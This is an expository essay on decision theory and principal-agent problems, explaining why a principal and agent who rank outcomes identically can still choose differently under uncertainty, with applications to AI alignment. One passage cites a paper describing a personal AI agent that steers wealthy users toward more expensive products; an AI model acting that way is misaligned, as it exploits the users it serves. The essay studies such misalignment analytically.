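# Why a principal and an agent who agree under full information can still choose differently

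## What it means to agree under full information

In economics, a principal is a person or group on whose behalf someone else, the agent, makes a decision. Examples include shareholders and a chief executive, a client and a lawyer, and a user and the AI system that books the user's travel. Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, described this relationship as one of the oldest and most common forms of social interaction.

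A principal may delegate because the agent is more capable, knows more, or has less valuable time, as Korinek and Balwit (2022) observe in *Aligned with Whom?*, an essay on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people want them to pursue). These advantages help only if the agent has some freedom to choose, and that freedom also lets the agent choose badly from the principal's point of view. This can happen even when the two want the same things, although economists mostly trace bad choices to agents whose goals differ from their principals'. A principal and an agent can rank every possible result in the same order, and pick the same option whenever they know what each option will bring, yet pick different options when they don't know. Neither has to be irrational or dishonest for this to happen.

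### An omelet with six eggs

A stock example in decision theory, from the statistician Leonard Savage, is a case of delegation. In the version in *Savage's Omelet* (Jeffrey, 2022), a cook has just broken five good eggs into a bowl when a helper, the cook's spouse, volunteers to finish the omelet. A sixth egg lies beside the bowl and must either go into this omelet or go to waste. The helper can break it straight into the bowl, break it into a saucer first to inspect it, or throw it away unopened. The cook is the principal and the helper is the agent.

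The three things the helper can do are acts. Whether the egg is good or rotten is the state. Briggs (2014), in *Decision Theory, Lecture 1*, describes the state as the part that is up to the world. The chooser has no direct control over it, and exactly one state obtains. An act and a state together produce an outcome. Savage built his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* on this scheme. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, explain that an act in Savage's system is a function from states to outcomes. Three acts and two states give six outcomes here. The table lists them, each with a pair of made-up numbers, the cook's first and the helper's second.

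| Act | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet (100, 100) | No omelet, five good eggs ruined (0, 0) |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash (98, 85) | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash (86, 60) |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, good egg wasted (88, 72) | Five-egg omelet (90, 75) |

The numbers are utilities, and for now only their order matters. Both people rank the outcomes the same way, with the six-egg omelet first, the six-egg omelet with a saucer to wash second, and so on down to no omelet.

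Suppose the cook and the helper could see through the shell. They would then have full information, because they would know whether the egg was good or rotten, and so know the outcome of each act. If the egg is good, both want it in the bowl (100 beats 98 and 88 for the cook, and 100 beats 85 and 72 for the helper). If it is rotten, both want it in the bin. The cook could therefore safely let the helper choose. Agreement under full information is a demanding condition, because the two have to put all six outcomes in the same order.

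Now close the shell again, and let both of them think there is a 10 percent chance that the egg is rotten. An order of outcomes no longer settles the matter, because every act has become a gamble between two outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats expected utility theory as the orthodox account of how to choose in such a case. The chooser takes the utility of each outcome that an act might have, multiplies it by the probability of the state that would produce it, and adds up the results:

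expected utility of an act = sum over states of (probability of the state × utility of the outcome in that state)

According to the theory, one should choose the act with the highest total. For the cook, the bowl comes to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, the saucer to 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 86 = 96.8, and the bin to 0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 90 = 88.2, so the cook would use the saucer. For the helper, the same calculation gives 90 for the bowl, 82.5 for the saucer and 72.3 for the bin, so the helper breaks the egg into the bowl, which leaves no breakfast one time in ten.

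The cook and the helper rank the outcomes identically, so the difference must lie in how far apart they place them. With a good egg, using the saucer lowers the cook's score by 2 points and the helper's by 15, while a ruined omelet scores 100 points below a perfect one for both. Relative to a dirty saucer, then, a ruined omelet is much worse for the cook than for the helper. A ranking omits these distances, and under full information nobody needs them. Korinek and Balwit write that once an agent's goals are fully specified in a given environment, the agent's actions are too (ties aside). That is right, but a ranking of outcomes fully specifies the goals only in an environment where every act has one known outcome.

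Using the saucer is the cook's best act under uncertainty, but neither person would choose it with full information, since a good egg belongs in the bowl and a rotten one in the bin. The saucer is useful only for finding out which kind of egg it is. So the cook could watch the helper deal with any number of eggs whose condition they both knew, and approve of every choice, without learning whether the helper would use the saucer when unsure. Hindsight doesn't help much either. After a rotten egg has gone into the bowl, both will agree that it should have gone into the bin, but the cook can't infer from this what the helper will do with the next egg.

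A principal and an agent who agree in this way can still choose differently for three reasons. They may have different information, and therefore different beliefs about the state. For example, a helper with the same utilities as the cook, who bought the eggs that morning and puts the chance of a rotten one at 1 percent, expects 99 from the bowl and about 97.9 from the saucer, and so uses the bowl. They may also have different risk attitudes, meaning that they differ in how much extra spread in results they will accept for a higher average, as the cook and the helper in the table do. Or some of the cost may be an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person deciding, as when the helper has already eaten and only the cook will go hungry. Someone who only sees the egg go into the bowl can't tell which of these reasons applies, and more than one may.

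### The agency problem in economics

People worried about agents long before there was a theory of them. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) opens with a passage from Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Smith thought that company directors, who manage other people's money, could not be expected to watch over it with the "anxious vigilance" of partners looking after their own, and he predicted negligence and waste.

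The mathematical work started with risk. *Agency Theory* (Eisenhardt, 1989), a review of the field for organization researchers, traces it to economists of the 1960s and early 1970s who studied how cooperating parties with different attitudes to risk should share it. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recalls that Robert Wilson and Stephen Ross asked when a principal and an agent who share risk in the best way will also have the same preferences among gambles. Their question is very close to the one about the omelet.

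In Ross's 1973 model the agent picks an act without knowing the state. Act and state together produce a payoff *w*. The agent receives a fee *f* that depends on the payoff, and the principal keeps the rest, *w − f*. No act is more tiring than any other, and the agent has no private project on the side. Write *G* for the agent's utility function and *U* for the principal's. Ross showed that the agent will always choose the act the principal most wants if the fee satisfies

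*U(w − f) = k · G(f) + c*, with *k* a positive constant and *c* any constant.

The principal's utility from what is left after the fee must be a stretched or shifted copy of the agent's utility from the fee. The two then have identical attitudes to risky payoffs. A 10 percent commission meets this condition if both parties are risk neutral, which means that they care only about the average amount of money, because the principal's nine tenths is always nine times the agent's one tenth. For other pairs, a fee that meets the condition may divide the risk between them inefficiently. Ross found that only a restricted family of utility functions, which he described as important but very limited, allows a fee that both meets the condition and divides the risk efficiently. So in this model the two parties' attitudes to risky payoffs don't match automatically, even though the agent is honest and the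 work takes no effort. Ross also assumed that the two parties hold the same beliefs, though he conceded that in some cases the only reason for having an agent is that the agent knows more.

Holmström credits James Mirrlees, in work from 1975, with the first general treatment of an agent who dislikes the principal's work and has to be motivated to do it. In the version Holmström presents, the agent chooses a level of effort *e* that the principal cannot see. The result *x* depends on effort and luck, and the principal pays a wage *s(x)* based on the result. The agent's utility is *u(s(x)) − c(e)*, the value of the wage minus the disutility of effort, and the principal gets *x − s(x)*. Pay that rises with results motivates the agent to work, but it also exposes the agent to luck, and the principal has to pay a risk-averse agent more to accept that risk. The best contract balances the benefit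 of motivating effort against the extra pay for risk.

This is what most people now mean by the agency problem. Jensen and Meckling applied a related idea to companies. They defined agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on guaranteeing good conduct, and a "residual loss", the money value of the remaining gap between the agent's decisions and those that would serve the principal best. In 2016 Holmström and Oliver Hart shared the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for their work on contract theory, which includes these models.

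### No hidden goal required

Eisenhardt distinguishes two problems that discussions of agency often conflate. The first is the agency problem, in which principal and agent have conflicting goals and the principal can't easily verify what the agent is doing. It usually takes the form of moral hazard, where the agent doesn't put in the agreed effort, or adverse selection, where the agent misrepresents his or her abilities. Eisenhardt's examples are a research scientist who works on a personal project on company time, and one who claims expertise that the employer can't judge. The second is the problem of risk sharing, in which principal and agent may prefer different actions merely because their risk preferences differ.

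The two cases differ in whether the disagreement would survive full information. Even if the scientist and the employer knew exactly what every project would yield, the scientist would still prefer the personal one. They disagree about which outcome is better, and uncertainty only helps the scientist hide that. The cook and the helper would have nothing left to disagree about once they both knew the condition of the egg.

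In Holmström's model, the principal can also get the ideal result in some cases, including when there is no uncertainty, but for a different reason. Without luck, the result reveals the agent's effort, so the principal can pay a fixed wage for results at or above the agreed level and nothing for results below it. The agent would still rather rest, and works because resting would mean losing the wage, whereas the helper would put a rotten egg in the bin without any contract.

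Some of the standard remedies therefore don't help. The cook can watch the helper the whole time and will discover nothing, because the helper is hiding nothing and would happily explain the choice of the bowl. The cook still loses 6.8 points, since by the cook's own numbers the bowl is worth 90 and the saucer 96.8. This counts as residual loss under Jensen and Meckling's definition, which depends only on how far the agent's decision falls short of the principal's best one.

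Eisenhardt also writes that an agent whose goals don't conflict with the principal's will do what the principal wants, monitored or not, and that the only remaining problem is how to share risk. The first claim is true if having the same goals means having the same utilities and the same beliefs. But most people who say that someone shares their goals probably mean that the person wants the same results in the same order, and the omelet is a counterexample to that version of the claim.

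The difference between these two meanings matters for AI because a system can pass every check in which the right result is known and still act against its user's wishes when it isn't. Testing a system on problems with an answer key is like testing the helper on labeled eggs. The textbook worry that an agent will avoid effort may matter less for AI, since Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that designers can in principle give AI agents reward functions without the human dislike of work. They add that designers, like the parties to a contract, cannot spell out every contingency, and so cannot be sure what a system is optimizing. A bad result also doesn't require a motive. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, defines one kind of misalignment, in which an agent recommends more expensive products to users it infers to be wealthy, without assuming that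 the agent has intentions or even a utility function. And as *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) emphasizes, people usually hand decisions to an AI system before they know which decisions will come up, so a user often has to choose a system before anyone knows which of its choices will depend on facts that nobody has yet.

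## Why agreement about known outcomes does not settle choices under uncertainty

A principal who can't foresee which decisions will come up needs an agent who would make the same choices the principal would in all of them. As the omelet example showed, ranking outcomes in the same order isn't enough. The table lists four strengths of agreement, from weakest to strongest, for a principal and an agent who both maximize expected utility. It ignores ties. In the table, *u* is the principal's utility function, *v* is the agent's, and *f* is a rule for converting the principal's numbers into the agent's (not the fee in Ross's model).

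| What the two share | Condition | Where it guarantees the same choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best act | In each state, the same act comes out on top for both | When they know the state, and only for the acts now on offer |
| Ranking | *v = f(u)*, with *f* increasing | When they know the state, whatever acts are on offer |
| Utility | *v = au + b*, with *a* above 0 | Also under uncertainty, if they agree on the probabilities |
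| Utility and probabilities | *v = au + b*, and the same probability for every state | In every problem |

Agreement under full information means a shared ranking of the acts, because two people who share only the best act can disagree when that act is unavailable. Suppose a helper hates washing up so much that he prefers a five-egg omelet with no saucer to wash over a six-egg omelet with one. He and the cook both want a good egg in the bowl and a rotten one in the bin. But if the egg is good and breaking it straight into the bowl is not an option, the cook will use the saucer and the helper will throw the egg away. Two people with the same ranking can't disagree in this way, because removing an option leaves the order of the others unchanged.

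Two parties can share a utility function even if they measure it with different units and zero points, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do for temperature. Suppose the agent's utility is *v = au + b*, where *u* is the principal's utility and *a* is positive. If they also hold the same probabilities, the agent's expected utility for any act is *a* times the principal's, plus *b*, so they rank all acts the same way and choose alike in every problem. They may still differ in how strongly they care, but this doesn't matter to someone who only wants the right choice made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory notes that one person may find the best outcome a dream come true while another finds it the best of a bad lot, even though they have the same preferences among all options, including lotteries.

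### Two illnesses and three drugs

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor with three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. The first will very probably relieve it without curing it. Of the other two, one will cure it completely and one will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* observes, the doctor ought to prescribe the first drug, even though it is the only one certain not to be the best.

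This becomes a case of delegation if a doctor, the agent, chooses the drug for the patient, the principal. The patient has illness A or illness B with equal probability. Drug A cures illness A but kills anyone who has illness B, and drug B does the reverse. The relief drug partly relieves either illness. Patient and doctor both rank cure above relief and relief above death. Both value cure at 10 and death at 0, but the patient values relief at 7 and the doctor values it at 4.

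| Drug | If illness A | If illness B | Patient's expected utility | Doctor's expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug A | Cure | Death | 5 | 5 |
| Drug B | Death | Cure | 5 | 5 |
| Relief drug | Relief | Relief | 7 | 4 |

Without a diagnosis, the patient would take the relief drug, while the doctor would try one of the cures, with a 50% chance of killing the patient. With a diagnosis, they would agree on the treatment. The patient assigns utilities of 0 to death, 7 to relief and 10 to a cure, while the doctor assigns 0, 4 and 10. The rule that converts the patient's utilities into the doctor's is increasing, so it preserves the ranking. However, it cannot be written as *au + b*, where *u* is the patient's utility, because keeping 0 and 10 fixed requires *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which would leave relief at 7.

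In the encyclopedia's treatment of Jackson's own case, death is −100, relief is 90 and a cure is 100. Adding 100 to each number and dividing by 20 changes no choice and makes them comparable with the patient's. The results are 0, 9.5 and 10, so they describe someone who puts relief even closer to a cure than the patient does.

Different beliefs alone can also lead the two to choose differently, as they did with the eggs. A doctor might have exactly the patient's utilities but think there is an 80 percent chance of illness A. That doctor expects a utility of 8 from drug A and 7 from the relief drug, and so prescribes drug A.

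A principal and an agent who agree under full information also agree under uncertainty when one act is best in every state, because finding out the state wouldn't change their choice. Ross identified a similar exception for payoffs in money. If one act pays more than any other whatever happens, it is the best act for everyone regardless of their attitude to risk, and the principal doesn't have to use the fee to steer the agent. Neither exception applies to the patient and the doctor, because no drug is best for both illnesses.

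### How gambles measure utility

A ranking of outcomes can't settle a choice between gambles, because numbers that represent only an order don't have meaningful averages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one gamble offers an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Relabeling the top outcome from 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so now the second looks better. If the numbers represent only an order, both labelings are equally correct, so there is no fact about which gamble is preferable.

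Getting numbers that mean more requires choices among gambles, a method Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in 1944. The patient is offered a choice between certain relief and a lottery that gives a cure with a known probability and death otherwise. The patient takes the relief when the chance of a cure is tiny and the lottery when it is nearly 100 percent. At some probability in between, the patient finds the two equally good, and that probability measures how far up the scale from death to cure relief lies. It is 70 percent for this patient, which is what putting relief at 7 out of 10 means, and 40 percent for the doctor.

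Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this works for anyone whose preferences among lotteries satisfy four conditions:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: someone who likes *B* at least as much as *A*, and *C* at least as much as *B*, likes *C* at least as much as *A*.
- Continuity: if *B* lies between *A* and *C*, some lottery between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.
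- Independence: replacing one prize in a lottery with a prize the person likes at least as much never makes the lottery worse.

Such a person chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function *u*. This function is unique up to scale and origin, meaning that any other function whose expected value represents the same preferences must equal *au + b*, with *a* above 0. Li (2025) proved both parts of the theorem in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, using Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step.

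The uniqueness half has a short proof, which Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, a set of lecture notes, gives in full. Suppose that *U* and *V* both represent one person's preferences. Take an outcome *x* that the person prefers to *y*, and any outcome *z* between them. The person finds *z* exactly as good as a lottery that gives *x* with some probability *λ* and *y* otherwise. Since both functions represent these preferences by expected value,

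*U(z) = λU(x) + (1 − λ)U(y)* and *V(z) = λV(x) + (1 − λ)V(y)*.

The same *λ* appears in both equations, because it is a fact about the person and not about either function. Solving the first equation gives *λ = (U(z) − U(y)) / (U(x) − U(y))*. Putting this into the second gives *V(z) = aU(z) + b*, where

*a = (V(x) − V(y)) / (U(x) − U(y))* and *b = V(y) − aU(y)*.

Both functions assign *x* a higher value than *y*, so *a* is positive. If *x* is the best outcome and *y* the worst, every other outcome lies between them or ties with one of them, and the proof is complete.

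The same argument shows how to find a choice on which two people will disagree. Suppose they share a ranking but their utilities are not related by *au + b*. Then their values of *λ* must differ for at least one outcome, because if all the values matched, their utilities would be related in that way. If they must choose between that outcome for certain and a lottery whose chance of the best prize lies between their two values, one will take the certain outcome and the other will take the lottery. The patient and doctor will disagree at any chance of a cure between 40 and 70 percent, which includes the 50 percent chance for an undiagnosed patient with two equally likely illnesses.

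Denti shows that if both parties satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and the agent never prefers an option that the principal likes less, then the agent either has exactly the same preferences as the principal or is indifferent among all lotteries. So an agent who is indifferent between some lotteries that the principal ranks, but not among all lotteries, must sometimes prefer one that the principal likes less.

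The recipe works for beliefs too. If the principal thinks an event has probability *p* and the agent thinks it has probability *q*, they will choose differently between a prize that depends on the event and the same prize with a known chance between *p* and *q*. A difference in beliefs cannot offset a difference in utilities in every problem at once if both people's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms. Savage proved that such preferences, over a sufficiently rich set of acts, determine a single probability function and a utility function that is unique up to scale and origin. Two people who rank all the acts in such a set the same way therefore share both.

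Requiring a principal and an agent to start with identical probabilities is too strict a condition for delegation, since the agent may know more. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* derives a different condition. If the agent is certain of its own beliefs and utilities, and the set of possible acts is rich enough, then a principal who prefers to delegate every problem must, on learning the agent's beliefs and utilities, come to share its preferences among acts and its view of which events are likelier. This requires much more than a shared ranking of outcomes. When the two have the same utilities, the condition reduces to total trust, in which the principal defers to the agent's expectations.

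People dispute two of the theorem's assumptions, continuity and independence. Continuity implies that a patient who prefers a cure to relief would accept some small chance of death to get it, but some people say they would accept none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a tiny chance of death for a modest reward. Independence is more disputed, because many people violate it in experiments without seeming irrational, and risk-weighted theories of choice do not assume it. If the principal and the agent follow different theories of choice, they may choose differently even with identical utilities and probabilities.

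### The break-even probability

Many choices under uncertainty come down to whether to act or leave things as they are. Suppose that acting gains *G* in utility if it succeeds and loses *L* if it fails, both measured against not acting, and that the chance of failure is *q*. Acting is better when

*(1 − q)G − qL > 0*, that is, when *q < G / (G + L)*.

The fraction *G / (G + L)* is the break-even probability, the chance of failure at which acting and not acting are equally good. Changing the unit of utility multiplies *G* and *L* by the same number, which cancels, and moving the zero point changes neither *G* nor *L*. The break-even probability therefore depends only on the ratio of gain to loss, which a ranking of the outcomes does not determine.

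The omelet fits this form if acting means using the bowl instead of the saucer. For the cook, success gains 2 points and failure loses 86, so the break-even probability of failure is 2/88, or about 2.3 percent. For the helper it is 15/75, or 20 percent. They choose differently because the chance of a rotten egg, 10 percent, lies between the two. In the medical case, acting means trying a cure instead of the relief drug. The patient would gain 3 or lose 7, and breaks even at 30 percent. The doctor would gain 6 or lose 4, and breaks even at 60 percent. The chance of failure is 50 percent, so the doctor would choose the cure and the patient would choose the relief drug.

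Medicine has a version of this formula. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes a rule from the physicians Pauker and Kassirer for treating a patient who may have a disease. Let *B* be the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and *H* the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds *1 / (1 + B/H)*, which equals *H / (B + H)*. Treatment fails here when the patient doesn't have the disease, so the highest acceptable chance of failure is *B / (B + H)*, which is again the break-even probability.

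Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds harm from the treatment compared with harm from the disease. In a made-up example, 20 percent of untreated patients with the disease suffer a serious complication, treatment prevents half of these complications, and treatment seriously harms 2 percent of the people who receive it. A patient who minds both harms equally should accept treatment when the chance of disease is above 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.2), or 20 percent. For a patient who minds harm from treatment three times as much, the threshold is 60 percent. Both would accept treatment if they knew they had the disease and refuse it if they knew they didn't, but at a 40 percent chance of disease, the first would accept and the second would refuse.

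Two parties with different break-even probabilities will still make the same choice most of the time if failure is usually very likely or very unlikely. They can also make the same choice by accident while disagreeing about both the stakes and the odds. For example, a principal who breaks even at a 30 percent chance of failure and estimates the chance at 20 percent will act, and so will an agent who breaks even at 60 percent and estimates it at 50 percent.

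### Curves and kinks

When two parties share a ranking but not a utility function, the graph of the rule *f* that links their utilities is not a straight line. Different attitudes to risk can cause this. Suppose the principal is risk neutral, with utility *u(x) = x* for an amount of money *x*, and the agent's utility is √*x*. Both prefer more money to less. Offered $36 for certain or a coin toss for $100 or nothing, the principal takes the toss, which is worth $50 on average. The agent takes the $36, because its utility is √36 = 6, while the expected utility of the toss is 0.5 × √100 = 5. The agent's certainty equivalent for the toss, the sure amount the agent would find equally good, is $25.

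The square root is concave, meaning that each equal gain adds less than the one before. Crawford (1991), in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, proves that, for smooth utility functions of money, one person's utility is a concave function of another's exactly when the first person is at least as cautious, meaning that their certainty equivalent is never higher, whatever the gamble. The three pairs of scores in the illness example have the same concave shape. The first 4 points on the doctor's scale become 7 on the patient's, and the remaining 6 become only 3, so the patient is the more cautious of the two.

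Two people's attitudes to risks involving several goods can be compared only if they rank the sure outcomes identically, an observation that Karni (1981), in *On the Correspondence Between Multivariate Risk Aversion and Risk Aversion*, credits to Kihlstrom and Mirman (1974). If their rankings differ, one may turn down a gamble because they don't want the prize, rather than because of the risk. When the outcomes are sums of money, the rankings always match, because every increasing utility function ranks larger sums higher.

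*f* can also bend because the agent bears a smaller share of the principal's losses than of the gains, even if the agent is risk neutral about money. Suppose that the agent earns a bonus of $10 for every $100 the principal gains and forfeits $2 for every $100 the principal loses. *f* is then five times as steep above zero as below it. Now consider a project that is equally likely to gain the principal $100 or lose the principal $200. The principal expects to lose $50, while the agent expects to earn 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $4 = $3 and goes ahead. The principal breaks even when the probability of a loss is 100/300, or 33 percent, and the agent when it is 10/14, or 71 percent. They still rank every known result alike, since the agent always earns more when the principal does.

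In Ross's model, the agent cares about a result only through the fee it brings. Curvature in the fee schedule and curvature in the agent's utility for money therefore have the same kind of effect on choices, and someone who sees only the choices may be unable to tell them apart.

Some burdens that the parties don't share, such as the agent's effort, don't produce an *f* at all, because the disagreement they cause can survive full information. Harris and Raviv (1979) also distinguish problems of effort from models such as Ross's, in which the parties' incentives diverge only because their attitudes to risk differ. An agent who loses nothing when the principal loses does have an *f*, but it is flat below zero. Such an agent never prefers a large loss to a small one, but has no reason to prefer the small one either.

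### Preferences over gambles are preferences too

A natural objection to all these examples is that the two parties were never aligned. The patient prefers certain relief to a coin toss between cure and death, the doctor prefers the toss, and these are preferences like any others. On this view, we learn from the examples only that people who want different things choose differently.

In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) imagine Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have a 50 percent chance of getting into the fashionable restaurant and are sure of a table at the other. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, while Kate chooses the mediocre one. In a footnote, they concede that one might make the same complaint here, that Kate never valued the restaurants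 as Nate does, since she puts more value on reliability.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method supports the complaint. According to the History of Economic Thought Website, they began with preferences among lotteries and deduced preferences among outcomes from them. Under this method, if going hungry counts as zero, Kate's choice means that the mediocre dinner is worth at least half as much to her as the fashionable one, so she and Nate have different utilities. Saying that they place the same value on each dinner requires a notion of value that doesn't come from gambles.

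The complaint is right about the word "preferences". If sharing someone's preferences includes sharing their preferences among gambles, then the patient and doctor didn't share preferences, and neither did the cook and helper. The calculations don't depend on how the word is used. But it would be a mistake to write the risk into the outcomes themselves, so that "death after a needless gamble" counts as a different outcome from "death". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that redescriptions like this can make any choice fit expected utility theory, which then rules nothing out. Preferences over such outcomes also couldn't be tested under full information, because nobody can take a needless gamble when the state is known.

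Choices among known outcomes can't reveal this difference, because every increasing *f* leads to the same choices in such cases. The cook couldn't learn how the helper would use the saucer by watching the helper with eggs of known condition. After a thousand faultless prescriptions for patients with confirmed diagnoses, the doctor's number for relief could still be anywhere between 0 and 10. Data in which people compare an AI system's finished outputs have the same limitation. The omelet example has six outcomes, so fixing the top and bottom of the scale leaves four numbers undetermined instead of one, and the ranking only gives their order.

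Choices under uncertainty reveal far more about how much the doctor values relief. If the doctor chooses a 50 percent chance of a cure over certain relief, relief must be worth less than 5. If the doctor then prefers certain relief to a 25 percent chance of a cure, relief must be worth more than 2.5. Each well-chosen gamble halves the range of possible values, and seven narrow it to less than a tenth of a point, if the doctor chooses consistently and believes the stated chances.

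Asking the doctor how much better a cure is than relief, without mentioning chances, is a less reliable shortcut, because two parties can agree on how much better one result is than another and still choose differently under uncertainty. For example, two officials who both judge a health program by the total welfare it produces will agree when one result is twice as good as another. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral uncertainty notes that utility could be any increasing function of total welfare, so twice the welfare need not mean twice the utility. One official may therefore prefer a safe program and the other a risky one.

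## Shared goals, different information and beliefs

Suppose a shop owner, the principal, lets an engineer, the agent, decide whether to install a software update on the tills. They have the same utilities but different beliefs. Both value a successful update at 10, a failed one at −100 and leaving the tills alone at 0, so installing the update is the better choice only if the probability of failure is below 10/110, or about 9.1 percent. The engineer thinks the update has a 5 percent chance of failing, which gives an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so he installs it. The owner thinks the chance is 15 percent, which gives an expected utility of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so she would have left the tills alone.

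### Why the estimates differ

Whether the engineer's choice is good for the owner depends on where their two estimates come from. Perhaps he has tried the update on a spare till and she hasn't seen the result. Before the test, both put the chance of failure at 15 percent. They also knew the test had an 80 percent chance of going well, which would lower that estimate to 5 percent, and a 20 percent chance of going badly, which would raise it to 55 percent. Without the test result, the owner would skip the update and get 0. If the engineer decides, he installs it only after a good test, so she expects 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6. Her gain comes from the cases where he installs the update and she would have skipped it.

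Perhaps, though, the owner also knows something. The engineer saw a good test, but she has heard that another shop had trouble with the update. Suppose they started from the same estimate, and that neither piece of news affects how likely the other is once it is settled whether the update will fail. Then Bayes' rule gives the odds of failure on all the evidence:

pooled odds = (engineer's odds × owner's odds) / starting odds.

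If both started at 10 percent, the pooled chance of failure is 7.7 percent, and they should install the update. If both started at 8 percent, it is 9.7 percent, and they should not. The pooled chance is higher in the second case because, with a lower starting point, the same two estimates imply weaker good news and stronger bad news. The engineer's 5 percent estimate alone therefore doesn't determine whether his choice is right given what the two know together.

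The owner and the engineer may instead have seen the same evidence and still disagree because they have different priors, the probabilities they held before seeing it. The engineer's estimate then contains no information that the owner lacks. By her estimate, she loses 6.5 on every such update he installs, while by his, she loses 4.5 on every one she blocks. She gains nothing from his choosing differently unless she has reason to think his prior is better than hers.

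In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu (2024) analyzed a model with two states and two acts, in which the principal and agent share a prior but only the agent sees a further signal. Delegation makes the principal strictly better off exactly when the signal can lead the agent to either act and the principal would make the same choice as the agent after each possible signal. If they have the same utilities, she always would, so the engineer's test is useful simply because its two possible results, 5 and 55 percent, lie on opposite sides of 9.1 percent.

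If the utilities differ too, the agent's information has to be strong enough to move the probability past both parties' break-even points. In the omelet example, these were 2.3 percent for the cook and 20 percent for the helper. Suppose the helper can hold the egg up to a light. If this leaves the chance of a rotten egg at either 1 or 30 percent, both would choose the same act in each case, and the cook's expected utility is 97.6 from delegating, compared with 96.8 from always using the saucer. If it leaves the chance at either 5 or 30 percent, they disagree when it is 5 percent, and the cook's expected utility from delegating is only 94.9.

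### Total trust

The owner knew which decision the engineer would face and which test he would run. Someone who appoints an agent for decisions that nobody has yet foreseen needs a more general condition. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, found one for parties with the same utilities. In their terms, a principal *values* an agent's beliefs if, in every possible decision, she expects to do at least as well by letting the agent choose as by picking any option herself. She *totally trusts* the agent if, for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*,

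*E*π[*X* | *E*(*X*) ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*.

Dorst and colleagues proved that a principal values an agent's beliefs if and only if she totally trusts the agent. Suppose *X* is anything with a numerical value, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the utility of an act. *E*(*X*) is the agent's estimate of *X*, whatever that turns out to be, and *E*π is the principal's estimate. Total trust means that if the principal learns only that the agent's estimate is at least *t*, her own estimate must also be at least *t*.

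Delegating everything requires total trust. Suppose this condition fails for some gamble, so that if the principal learned that the agent estimates it at 5 or more, she would estimate it at only 3. If the agent chooses between this gamble and a sure payment just below 5, it takes the gamble whenever its estimate is 5 or more. In those cases the principal expects only 3 from the gamble, so she would have done better to take the sure payment herself.

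Conversely, total trust implies that if the principal learns that the agent rates one option at least as highly as another, she will too. This follows from applying the condition to the difference between the two options, with a threshold of 0. When there are two options, once she learns which one the agent chose, she therefore expects it to be at least as good as the other, so she can't expect to do better by fixing on one option in advance. The full proof extends this to any finite number of options.

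*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* gives an example with two states, *a* and *b*, which the principal considers equally likely. The agent must choose between a bet on *a* and a bet on *b*. Each pays 1 if it wins and −1 if it loses. The principal doesn't know what the agent believes, but she knows what it would believe in each state.

| True state | Agent's probabilities for *a* and *b* | Agent's estimates for the bets on *a* and *b* | Agent's choice | Principal gets |
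| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *a* | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, −0.6 | Bet on *a* | 1 |
| *b* | 0.1, 0.9 | −0.8, 0.8 | Bet on *b* | 1 |

The principal expects 0 from either bet if she chooses for herself, but she gets 1 for certain if she delegates. The condition for total trust also holds. For instance, if she learns that the agent's estimate for the bet on *a* is at least 0.6, she can infer that the state is *a*, and her own estimate rises to 1.

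An agent's beliefs can be just as informative without deserving trust. Dorst and colleagues describe an "anti-expert" that always assigns probability 0.2 to the true state. This agent would always choose the losing bet, so the principal would get −1 for certain. If she knew its beliefs, she could bet the opposite way and win every time, but she should never let it choose for her.

In the first example, a principal who learns that the agent gives *a* a probability of 0.8 becomes certain of *a* rather than adopting 0.8 herself, because the agent has that belief only in state *a*. The agent hasn't drawn this conclusion because it is unsure what its own beliefs are. Dorst and colleagues call such an agent modest. An older principle, Reflection, requires the principal to adopt the probabilities she learns the agent has. She can't do this with a modest agent, because once she learns its probabilities,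 she knows something about its beliefs that it doesn't. Total trust is a weaker requirement, and it is equivalent to Reflection if the agent is certain of its own beliefs and the principal defers on every question.

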